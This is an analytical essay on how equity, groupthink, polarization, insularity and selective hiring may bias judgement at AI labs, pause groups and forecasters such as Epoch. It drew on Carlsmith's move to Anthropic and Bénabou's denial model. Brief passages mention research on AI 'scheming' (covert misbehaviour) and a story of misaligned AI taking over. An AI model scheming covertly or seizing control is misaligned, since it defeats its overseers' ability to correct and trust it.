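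### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after spending almost seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating how dangerous AI might be. His job was to help write the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. He published a long account of why he joined and how the job might distort his judgement.

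One of his worries was that equity could make him less willing to push for anything that hurt Anthropic commercially. He planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value. He admitted some risk would remain.

He also feared that Anthropic might be an echo chamber. He had already published his main views on AI, and he intended to stay in touch with people who saw the subject differently. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his colleagues, since his colleagues might be right.

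Before starting at Anthropic, he negotiated terms to protect his public writing. The company would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he was not speaking for the company. He still expected informal pressure, and said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.

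Finally, because people might take his move as an endorsement of Anthropic, he explained how far he endorsed it. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but also that the technology it and others were building had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them, including Anthropic, to try.

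Most of these precautions rely on Carlsmith to notice when something has gone wrong, and the bias he is guarding against would make that harder. Someone whose views had drifted towards the company's would probably feel they had learned something. His earlier publications are a better safeguard, because others can compare them with his later writing and ask what evidence explains any change.

A critic objected that Carlsmith should not take equity at all. Someone who judges a model's character may have to conclude that further training or release is unsafe, and the critic thought it a basic precaution that such a person should not lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, but he accepted the equity anyway, at least for the time being. He wanted money to give away, but also for his security, his family and his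 own projects.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Labs could pay safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as other staff. If labs instead expected safety staff to turn down equity without extra cash to replace it, safety work would pay much less than work on making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the latter. Another participant in the discussion thought equity might even help inside a company, because colleagues may listen more readily to a warning from someone who would lose money along with them. The public, however, finds a person with no shares easier to believe.

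Carlsmith's reasons for wanting the money do not address the critic's point about judging whether a model is safe. Cash of equal value would have met most of his needs and left him with less to lose from a decision to stop.

### Equity pledged to charity

Some Anthropic employees have promised much of their equity to charity. One of them, who had made a legally binding pledge of half, argued that a bias remains even without a selfish motive, because a donor who wants charities to receive as much as possible still wants the share price to rise. The employee added that giving up one's own shares would barely help, because colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes, and those sums also depended on the company's success. The employee thought that friends and colleagues distorted people's views much more than equity did. Thaler's results give this view some support, but a shareholder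 also has a motive to believe it.

Anthropic's matching scheme increases the amount at stake. For each share that longer-serving employees pledge, the company gives three more, and the employee described the limit as half of a person's equity. Suppose someone with $10 million in shares pledges $5 million. Anthropic adds $15 million, so the charities are due $20 million and the person keeps $5 million. If the share price then falls by 10%, they lose $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. Their personal stake has halved, but the total they care about has grown from $10 million to $25 million. Bias from an altruistic stake may also be harder to notice, because protecting the stake feels like a duty.

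The documents for the 2026 share offering disclose the terms of this giving. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company has also put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, but Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. By one estimate, the pledges were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month later, they were worth $112 billion at the offer price. If the founders fulfil the pledges, they will still have about $28 billion between them at that price, or $4 billion each on average.

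The offering also makes it easier to give up the conflict of interest. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, those who judge whether models are safe will be able to do so, and keeping the shares will more clearly be a choice.

Safety groups could acquire a similar conflict. On 23 November 2026, the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $144 billion, a total that varies with the share price. Much of it may go to causes such as global health or animal welfare. But a safety group that hopes for some of it has a reason to criticize Anthropic less, and a group that succeeded in winning a pause might reduce the money available to everyone. Anthropic is already a large funder in AI policy. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

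Anthropic has accepted the principle behind the objection to Carlsmith's equity in the design of its most senior oversight. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by "financially disinterested trustees", which generally has the power to choose a majority of the board. The trustees have to judge whether the company is serving humanity, a standard vague enough to leave room for bias. Experts interviewed in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure this. On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders and employees, who have the most to lose from a fall in the share price, can overrule the trust if they act together.

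## How a group can come to deny bad news together

Members of an organization watch how their colleagues take bad news, and they depend on what those colleagues do next. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for a pattern he saw in disastrous policy decisions, such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Members of a close-knit group wanted so much to agree that they stopped judging their options realistically. The symptoms included an illusion of invulnerability, self-censorship and pressure on anyone who dissented.

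Janis expected groupthink in cohesive groups that hear little from outsiders and whose leaders already prefer one decision. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) applies these conditions to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which had to judge whether its own new particle collider could destroy the planet. CERN looked highly vulnerable to groupthink by these criteria. The collider has since run for years without destroying the planet, so a group can meet these conditions and still be right.

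Later researchers disputed Janis's account of the episodes he studied. His list of symptoms also doesn't explain why people with a lot to lose would ignore a warning.

### A model of shared denial

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, offered a mathematical answer. Events in the model run in this order:

1. A group of people share a project, and all of them see the same news about it. With probability *q* the news is good, and effort on the project is worth θH. Otherwise the news is bad, and effort is worth only θL.
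2. Each member who sees bad news either faces it or explains it away. Explaining it away may take some mental strain, *m*.
3. Each member either works on the project, at a cost *c*, or holds back.
4. While they wait for the result, members feel hope or dread in proportion to the payoff they expect. The number *s*, their taste for hope, sets how much these feelings matter to them.
5. The project ends, and each member receives θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others], where θ is θH or θL.

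The number α is the share of a member's payoff that depends on their own effort, and the discount factor δ sets how much later payoffs count.

Members who habitually deny bad news can't fool themselves completely. They know they would remember good news whatever had happened, so they believe it only with the original probability *q*. Members who normally accept bad news trust their memories fully, so if they denied it once, they would be convinced that the news had been good.

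In the model, members affect one another only because each is better or worse off for what the others do, and this is enough to make denial spread. Nobody copies better-informed colleagues or fears punishment for speaking up.

If the news is bad but effort still does some good (θL is above zero), colleagues who ignore the news and keep working help everyone. They make the situation less bleak and so easier to face, which keeps denial from spreading as readily. If effort instead does harm (θL is below zero), colleagues in denial make things worse. Anyone who accepts the news must then also face the damage those colleagues are about to do, which makes denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

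### A worked example

Suppose the news is good nine times in ten (*q* = 0.9), and effort is then worth 10 (θH = 10). Otherwise the news is bad and effort loses 20 (θL = −20). Half of each member's payoff depends on the others (α = 0.5). The other parameters are *c* = 1, δ = 1 and *m* = 0. The table gives the total payoff, including feelings, for a member with *s* = 1 who has just seen bad news.

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
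|---|---|---|
| Member faces the news | 0 | −20 |
| Member denies it | −1 | −14 |

If everyone faces the news, everyone stops work and nobody gains or loses. A member who alone denied it would spend 1 on effort, lose 10 from that effort, and gain 10 in enjoyment from expecting to earn 10. The total is −1, which is worse than the 0 from facing the news.

Now suppose the colleagues deny it. A member who accepts the bad news will lose 10 because of the colleagues' work and suffer 10 of dread beforehand, for a total of −20. A member who joins the denial loses 1 in effort and 20 when the project fails, but until then expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Enjoying that prospect adds 7, so the total is −14. Denial is now better, even though it makes the real loss larger.

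Realism and denial can therefore each sustain themselves in the same group, with the same evidence. In general, this is possible for some values of *s* when

(1 − *q*)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side is a member's basic incentive to believe in the project, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. The right side is the loss the member suffers because of other people's delusions, which the member can avoid thinking about by staying in denial. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the right side is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the condition holds.

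Two thresholds for *s* mark out the range:

- Everyone can stay realistic up to *s* = (*m*/δ + *c* − δαθL) / θH = 11/10 = 1.1.
- Everyone can be in denial from *s* = (*m*/δ + *c* − δαθL) / (αθL + *q*(θH − θL)) = 11/17, or about 0.65.

Below 0.65 everyone faces the news, and above 1.1 everyone denies it. In between, either can happen. The thresholds fall quickly as members come to depend more on each other:

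| Share of payoff that depends on others | Realism possible up to | Full denial possible from |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 1) | *s* = 2.1 | *s* = 3.0 |
| Half (α = 0.5) | *s* = 1.1 | *s* = 0.65 |
| Three quarters (α = 0.25) | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.27 |

A person with *s* = 1.5 would always face bad news when working alone and, without any change in character, would always deny it as a member of this group.

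Denial also makes good news less valuable, because members who would have ignored a warning can never be sure that there wasn't one. With *s* = 1, good news is worth 19 to a realistic member and only 16 to one in denial. Averaged over good and bad news, denial leaves each member 4.1 worse off, so before any news arrives, they would all agree to face it. But once bad news arrives, a group with *s* above 3 is happier not knowing, and nobody in it wants to listen to whoever brings it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, and it is why he wants organizations to protect dissenters before bad news arrives.

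In a hierarchy, denial spreads from managers to workers. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager ignores a warning, while the manager loses little if workers are too optimistic. The workers' beliefs therefore follow the manager's much more than the reverse. Whether the manager consistently faces bad news or consistently denies it, the workers do the same.

### Evidence for the model

The model shows only that shared denial could arise this way, not that it does. When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied such denial across a whole firm or market. The supporting evidence came from case studies, official inquiries and research on individuals.

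The evidence for the individual part has since improved. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to recognize patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at identifying the patterns that threatened them, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. The bias disappeared when people could only gain money, so Engelmann and colleagues think negative emotions are an important driver. This fits a model in which people try to escape dread.

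The model fits less well with Thaler's finding that people did not favour good news about the world, so it is safest to apply where members have something personal to lose. Bénabou also derives similar results without assuming hopeful feelings, for people who prefer to find out later. They avoid learning the news at all, and this avoidance also spreads when other people's ignorance adds to the risks they bear.

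A rival explanation is that staff know the bad news and keep quiet. McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, argues that organizations reward people for reports that please their managers. Middle managers at Nokia knew that the company's phone software was failing but still sent up optimistic reports. Bénabou treats the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a case of groupthink, while McEntire treats it as one in which engineers knew of the fault and signed off on the launch.

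How people handle their own money can help show whether they believe what they tell others. Staff who secretly expected disaster would protect themselves. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it although they could have. Managers who worked in mortgage securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. Both groups seem to have believed what they were saying. This matters for the remedy because an anonymous reporting channel helps staff who know of a danger but does little for those who have convinced themselves there is none.

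### Labs

Suppose internal tests suggest that a lab's next AI system is too dangerous to build. In Bénabou's model, that is the bad news, and "effort" is continuing to build the system. Bénabou thinks shared delusion is most likely in enterprises that have new and complex technology, are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and are hard for their members to get out of. Lab staff hold shares they may be unable to sell, and their skills and reputations depend on the industry. If the executives don't take the tests seriously, an engineer who does has to live with expecting a disaster and being unable to prevent it, so finding a flaw in the tests would be more comfortable.

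However, the fit is imperfect in several ways. Lab leaders often talk openly about catastrophe, and more than 1,200 AI workers have asked the US government to help prepare for a slowdown, so labs are hardly denying that AI is dangerous. If they are denying anything, it is probably a narrower claim, such as that their own safety plan is inadequate. An outsider would find that kind of denial harder to detect.

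The simple version of the model also sets the value of stopping at zero. But if one lab stops, a rival may build the same thing. If the disaster would then happen anyway, colleagues who keep building add little to the harm, so there is less pressure to share their denial. Bénabou's fuller version allows for this. The relevant group may also be the whole industry, because an employee can't escape an AI catastrophe by resigning. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming, where everyone depends on everyone else and nobody can leave.

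Finally, everyone in the model sees the same news and knows it is bad, whereas the results of a real safety test are usually open to dispute. Ambiguity allows more wishful thinking, as Engelmann and colleagues found, but it also means that an employee who dismisses a worrying result may have good reasons.

### Pause groups

One kind of bad news for a pause group would be that its campaign is backfiring, for instance because its protests are turning legislators against AI regulation. This fits the model well, because each volunteer who carries on damages a cause the others care about, and a volunteer who admits that the campaign is backfiring has to watch the others do that damage. Yet Bénabou lists political mobilization among the activities in which optimism is always valuable to others. The optimism that keeps volunteers going while a campaign does some good could also keep them going after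 it starts doing harm.

If a campaign achieves nothing at all (θL = 0 in the worked example), denial is no longer contagious. But a mistaken member then loses very little, only the effort, so anyone with *s* above about 0.11 would go on believing in the campaign whether or not their colleagues did.

The other kind of bad news would be that AI is less dangerous than the group has claimed. The model fits this case poorly, because the news is bad for the organization but good for its members, who would be safer than they thought. If members simply enjoyed hopeful beliefs, they would drift towards accepting it. The model applies only if we assume that they enjoy believing that their work matters or that they were right all along. This extra assumption is plausible, given how strongly pride and loyalty biased Thaler's participants. Bénabou mentions that the model can be reversed for people who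 mind disappointment more than they enjoy hope, which would produce a collective "defensive pessimism", but he thinks this is less relevant in practice.

Volunteers can also leave more easily than lab staff, because they would lose friends and perhaps a sense of purpose, but rarely an income. Volunteers' leaders have more at stake, and the model suggests that volunteers will copy those leaders' attitude to bad news.

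### How like-minded discussion makes views more extreme

Groups can also become more extreme when there is no bad news to deny. In 2005, researchers brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs talked in separate groups. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, reported that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. This is group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already leaned.

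Members of each group also came to agree more with one another. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so people were not just saying what the rest of the group wanted to hear.

A group can be right to become more extreme. If each member knows a different good argument for the same conclusion, they should all become more confident after sharing them. But the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups moved in opposite directions, so to the extent that they disagreed about facts, at least one of them moved away from the truth. A group advocating an AI pause that discusses whether a pause is necessary, and a lab that discusses whether a release is safe, could move further apart in the same way.

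Sixty-three people in one state is a small sample, and deliberation doesn't always polarize people. Sunstein (2000) notes that groups organized by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarize, and attributes this to their setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue. The materials a group reads before deliberating seem to affect whether it polarizes.

### Not hearing opponents and not trusting them

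A group may fail to learn from its opponents because it never hears them or because its members have learned to dismiss them as untrustworthy. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose distinction McEntire summarizes, calls the first an epistemic bubble and the second an echo chamber.

A bubble and an echo chamber can look identical from outside, since everyone agrees in both. But people in a bubble who hear a good opposing argument may find it interesting and change their minds, while members of an echo chamber already have a reason to discount whoever made it. Sunstein (2009) points out that once a separated group can discredit outsiders' views, nothing interrupts its polarization as members keep talking.

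A pause group would build an echo chamber if it taught recruits that anyone at a lab who sounds reassuring has sold out. So would a lab that taught its staff that all critics are ignorant of the technology. Such claims are sometimes true of a particular person, but members who treat them as a general rule have an excuse never to check each case.

### How insular the AI safety community is

Many of the people who work on existential risk from AI know one another. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often share offices, houses, friends and partners. Many depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. Coefficient Giving alone, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put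 more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues observed the AI safety community's web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions to study how it produces knowledge. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their findings, the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and relatively few people have a large influence on policy. Its members work throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organizations, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research. If members share a mistake, many institutions may hear it from advisers who appear to be independent of one another.

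Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to compare AI safety with AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased algorithms. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. Ethics researchers were nearly as inclined to stay within their own field as safety researchers were (68.2% against 73.5%).

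Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network probably makes the two camps look more separate than they are. They classified papers by keywords, and 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. They left out preprints and forum posts, where a good deal of safety research appears. People can also read and respect the work of researchers they never write with, so co-authorship can't distinguish a bubble from an echo chamber.

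Other evidence suggests some of both. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) examined how safety and ethics researchers regard research on human subjects. It attributes their differences largely to low familiarity with the methods, as one would expect in a bubble, but also to incompatible standards of evidence, which more exposure might not resolve. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me," which also fits a bubble.

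The AI safety field also shows signs of distrust. Eight of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 thought the field was too insular, and some of them said it had been too quick to dismiss the concerns of AI ethicists. Holly Elmore, a pause campaigner, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that some people wanted to work only with people who shared their views. Four of the 17 thought too many people in the field adopted the views of a few leading figures. This resembles the trickle-down in Bénabou's model, although people may defer to a leader because they think the leader knows more.

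Labs also filter their own research. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar for publication than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that the review process influenced which projects people were willing to start. A lab that works like this will gradually accumulate evidence for its own position even if nobody suppresses a finding, because researchers won't start some of the projects that would have produced unwelcome results.

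Members of the safety community can reply that they have vetted their views unusually well. They have been arguing about the danger of AI for about two decades, and Transformer acknowledges that their forums host detailed, good-faith discussions of a kind rare in academic venues. Peer review at computer science conferences is slow and often poor. The interviews also revealed more disagreement than an outsider might expect. Seven of the experts accepted the story of misaligned AI taking over to some degree, two rejected it, and nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument. If discussion among like-minded people had affected them as it did the citizens of Boulder, their views would probably vary less.

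This defence is partly right. But the interviewer chose people for their diversity of opinion, which makes the field look more divided, and all 17 accepted at least to some extent that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Long argument among such people is a good test of which safety method is most promising, but a much weaker test of the belief they share, since none of them has much reason to attack it. Transformer cites a paper that raises this worry about research on "scheming" (covert misbehaviour by AI systems). The paper warns that a small, tight-knit set of people write most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and may read too much into what they see.

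Outsiders are partly to blame for the lack of scrutiny. Until recently, according to Krueger, most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", and few people closely examine an idea they have dismissed. Students now compete fiercely to enter the field, so many new people are encountering its assumptions, but the programmes that train them often get their money from the same few donors.

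## Hiring people who share the organization's beliefs

A group's average belief can be wrong even if every member reasons well and nobody influences anyone else, because people with certain beliefs may be more likely to join or stay. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Committed organizations are prone to it because many practise ideological hiring, choosing staff for their beliefs or values as well as their skill. Those that don't can still end up with a skewed staff, since few people apply to work for a cause they think is mistaken.

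### How selection skews a group

Suppose the true risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Many people study the question honestly, each makes some random error, and their estimates spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so their average is the correct 10%. Now suppose a lab attracts only people with estimates below 5%, and a group campaigning for a pause in AI development attracts only people with estimates above 15%. The lab's staff will average 2.5% and the campaign group's 17.5%. Selection alone makes the second average seven times the first, though nobody in either place reasoned badly.

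Hiring more people doesn't help. The average estimate in a lab with ten thousand such employees would still be 2.5%, and the employees would probably feel surer of it, because one who asked every colleague would never hear a number above 5%. Their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, since anyone who disagreed would be working somewhere else. The lab is missing the estimates of the people who never joined, who in this example are three quarters of those who studied the question.

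The filter doesn't have to be strict to shift the average belief. Suppose people's willingness to join the lab falls steadily from 100% for those who put the risk at zero to 0% for those who put it at 20%. The average risk estimate among those willing to join would then be 6.7%. If willingness to join a pause group rose steadily from 0% to 100% over the same range, the average would be 13.3%.

Departures have the same effect. Suppose a lab starts with 80 people: 40 with estimates below 10%, who average 5%, and 40 with estimates above 10%, who average 15%. Each year half of the more worried employees resign and the lab doesn't replace them. After two years it has 40 of the less worried and 10 of the more worried, and the average has fallen from 10% to 7%. Nobody has changed their mind, but an outsider might conclude that the staff had grown calmer as they learned more about the technology.

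This example assumes that the true risk is 10%. If it were 2%, the lab's staff would be closer to the truth than the people the lab failed to attract. The example shows how honest groups can come to disagree, but not which group is right.

### Selective hiring and departures at OpenAI

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 essay about AI companies, imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. To a company that cared only about its finances, the end of the world would be no worse than bankruptcy, so it would gamble. Its employees would refuse if they knew the odds. But people's beliefs about the odds vary, and if the company hires those who think the risk is low enough to accept, its whole staff will sincerely support the gamble, even if nobody planned this. The essay lists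 other mechanisms, such as hiring people too shy to object, replacing dissenters, and compartmentalization (keeping teams apart so that nobody can see the whole danger). It presents them as possibilities and asks insiders which of them occur.

An OpenAI employee replied that selective hiring was "very real", that many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. The employee thought compartmentalization mattered little, at least so far, because few people's level of worry depended on it. The employee also knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, in complicated circumstances, and said that most of the others who left had felt unhappy or sidelined.

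Another participant objected that a company filters against worried people if it discourages them from applying and sidelines the ones it has. That seems to be the effect, whether or not anyone intended it. It could also happen fast, since OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, so about half its staff at any time had joined within the past year.

The employee also guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take extinction from AI seriously, and that for most of them the job was just a job. This was one person's impression in 2025, and in 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers asked for help preparing for a slowdown. If the impression was accurate, though, the worked example makes the labs look better than they are, because it assumes that everyone has studied the question.

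Selection may also explain why staff at several labs each believe their own company would use its power better than any rival that took its place. People who believe this about a company are the most willing to work there, so the belief would be common at every lab even if it were true of only one.

### Values, factual beliefs and conduct

An employer that asks for "aligned" staff may want people with certain values, such as caring more about preventing a catastrophe than about their own careers. It may want people with certain factual beliefs, such as that AGI will arrive soon or that a pause would work. Or it may care about conduct, such as whether they will keep confidences, report results their employer dislikes, and stay out of businesses that profit from what they learn.

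Screening applicants for factual beliefs skews a group's estimates directly, and it ties the organization to its position when it only needs people committed to its mission. Screening for values can have a similar effect because values and beliefs are correlated. Most people who want to spend their careers preventing an AI catastrophe think one is fairly likely, so a pause group that asked applicants only how much they cared about the danger would still recruit mostly people who thought a catastrophe was relatively likely. Conduct is less closely tied to belief, but some rules of conduct are acceptable only to people who already agree with the organization.

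### The Epoch AI dispute

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, three researchers from the forecasting non-profit Epoch AI, launched Mechanize to build the training environments and tests that would let AI take over ordinary jobs. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. On their website, they described the potential market as "absurdly large", noting that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor and that others questioned Epoch's integrity.

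Some of the anger came from people who had thought of Epoch as a safety organization, partly because Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars. But Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he had helped start it to get better evidence about AI and its risks, that he had become more skeptical of those risks as he learned more, and that his staff held a range of views. He also favored faster AI development on balance. He pointed out that two well-known forecasts of very rapid AI progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both.

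One critic argued that forecasting organizations should be more careful about whom they hire, because employees take the skills and standing they gain with them when they leave, and because outsiders would share less with forecasters who might use the information to speed up AI. An Epoch employee replied that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble" and that the safety community should not rely on forecasts made only by its own advocates.

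The employee had the stronger argument. If a forecasting group drawn from the whole range in the worked example turned away everyone whose estimate was below 5%, its average would rise from 10% to 12.5%, and readers who took it for a neutral source would be misled. One of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. People who expect it within five years need a colleague who will argue for that view, even if they find it absurd.

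The critic answered that the screen could be less crude, because a person can expect AGI to arrive late, or think the danger small, and still not want to speed it up. Such people exist. One participant thought the risk of extinction was low, perhaps as low as one in a thousand, and still considered it very bad. But someone who sees little danger and enormous benefits has an obvious reason to want AI sooner, so a screen against accelerating AI would probably remove most of the skeptics as well.

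The critic then offered and endorsed a compromise that ChatGPT had written. An organization would hire people with any view of the risk but set firm limits on conduct, so that founding a company that speeds up AI would count as a betrayal. ChatGPT compared this to journalism, where people disagree about politics but agree not to take bribes from those they cover, though the critic thought there were better analogies. An opponent thought that a contract imposing such limits would probably be illegal, and that even an informal rule strong enough to work would drive away the nonconformists it was meant to accommodate. ChatGPT had conceded much of this in the compromise, warning that the range of beliefs could still collapse if only the more worried researchers accepted the limits.

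A rule against former staff using what they learned in ways their old employer dislikes would also bind people whom the critics admire, such as those who left OpenAI over safety and draw on their experience there to criticize it. A duty to protect particular confidential information avoids that problem, and many employees already accept one. But when someone asked what information Mechanize's founders had misused, the critic answered that the founders were recklessly accelerating AI. A confidentiality rule would not have addressed that complaint, which was about their goal.

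Others suggested changing who leads such organizations or how donors fund them. Some thought Epoch's mistake had been to give Besiroglu a say in choosing projects. But passing people over because of their opinions would teach their colleagues to hide theirs, and Besiroglu had been associate director from the beginning. Another participant noted that Epoch had raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, and wondered whether an organization whose views change during such a period should return the unspent money. Refunds might be fair to donors, but they would penalize forecasters for changing their minds. Telling donors promptly about the change would do less harm.

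The critic later proposed funding a competitor to Epoch, and someone at Epoch welcomed the idea. Variety between organizations is easier to arrange than variety inside one, because each can keep its own culture. In the worked example, the average of the lab's 2.5% and the pause group's 17.5% is exactly right, but only because the two filters shift the estimates by equal amounts in opposite directions, which real filters are unlikely to do.

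The most defensible rules are probably narrow and apply to all staff, whatever they believe. Dyos reported that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing Mechanize. To handle such departures, an organization could require staff to disclose a new venture early and then give up access to unpublished work. These rules would not have prevented Mechanize's founding, and an organization that wants to employ real skeptics has to accept that some will act on their views.

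### What shared beliefs are good for

*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show how shared beliefs and values affect a firm. In the model, managers delegate more and monitor less. Members are more satisfied, put more effort into carrying out plans, coordinate faster, communicate more, and spend less time on internal politics. But they also experiment less and collect less information, presumably because people who already agree on an answer see little point in checking it.

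The American government provides good evidence on motivation because a change of president suddenly gives employees a new mission. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) links federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. It examines 1,079,923 contracts overseen by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. To separate the effect of political agreement from differences in skill, it compares each officer's results under presidents of the officer's own party with their results under other presidents, adjusting for changes that affected all officers at the time.

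The average contract ran 18.6% over its initial cost. When officers and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the initial cost, or roughly 6% of the average overrun. Most of the effect came from contracts of $25,000 or more, where the difference was 1.8 percentage points, or $18,000 on a $1 million contract. On smaller contracts it was 0.4 points, which could be chance. Longer contracts also had worse delays. The effect was about the same size when Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama, so it doesn't seem to come from one party or one president.

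Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers under a president from the other party got harder contracts or heavier workloads, or that good work counted less toward their promotion. They think morale is the likely cause. In a large government survey, employees reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their organization's mission when their own party held the White House. The survey didn't ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's department, sex and minority status, which makes this part of the evidence weaker.

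A committed organization that hires people who doubt its mission can therefore expect them to perform worse, though apparently not by much. The difference might be larger in a small campaign group that depends on enthusiasm, or smaller because applicants know what they are joining, whereas the officers had the change imposed on them. The study measured how well people carried out decisions, not whether officers who disagreed with the president would have given better advice.

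### Why an adviser who disagrees may work harder

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who relies on an adviser for evidence. Both want the decision to fit the facts, but they openly disagree about what the facts are likely to be. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and the decision maker can't observe that effort. An adviser who finds evidence can reveal or hide it, but can't fake it.

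Suppose the head of a lab must decide how many weeks to test a model before releasing it. The head's best guess is 10 weeks. The head and each adviser put a standard deviation of 4 weeks on their own guesses. A study would give an unbiased estimate, also with a standard deviation of 4 weeks, so the head would choose the midpoint between 10 weeks and the study's estimate. In this example, the harm from a wrong decision is the square of the error. The table gives the harm that two possible advisers would expect.

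| | Adviser who also expects 10 weeks | Adviser who expects 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the head decides without a study | 16 | 52 |
| Harm if the head sees a study | 8 | 17 |
| Value of the study to the adviser | 8 | 35 |

The like-minded adviser thinks a study would only refine a sensible guess. The other adviser thinks the head is about to make a mistake, and expects a study to give a figure of around 16 weeks and raise the decision to 13. The study is worth more than four times as much to that adviser, who will therefore work harder to produce one, even if the two advisers are equally able.

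These figures optimistically assume that the adviser reports whatever the study finds. If the study pointed to 8 weeks, the head would choose 9. The adviser, who had expected 16, would now think 12 was right and would rather keep quiet so that the decision stayed at 10. A head who understands this will take silence as a hint that the adviser found evidence for less testing, and will choose fewer than 10 weeks. The adviser then has another reason to work hard, because having nothing to report would also lead the head to choose less testing, but the organization still loses the results that the adviser hides.

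More disagreement thus brings more effort and more concealment. Che and Kartik show that the best adviser disagrees at least a little, because a small disagreement increases effort and causes almost no concealment. The disagreement has to be about the facts. An adviser who simply likes long tests, but agrees with the head about what a study would find, has less reason to carry one out. In their summary of the work, they add that the benefit depends on the decision maker keeping the final say, because an adviser who could set the testing period could choose 16 weeks without persuading anyone.

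The model leaves out self-persuasion. An adviser who spends months looking for evidence to change the boss's mind is preparing one side of a case, and doing that shifted the beliefs of the debaters and law students. Over time, the adviser might come to disagree with the boss more than the evidence supports, and hide more evidence.

Bias can also be useful in people who check on others. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that officials who work because they care about the job should be biased, sometimes in favour of the people they deal with and sometimes against them. In a range of agencies, bias against those people produces more efficient outcomes. A tax inspector who distrusts taxpayers might read their returns more carefully. By analogy, a lab might want its safety testers to be somewhat suspicious of the teams whose models they test.

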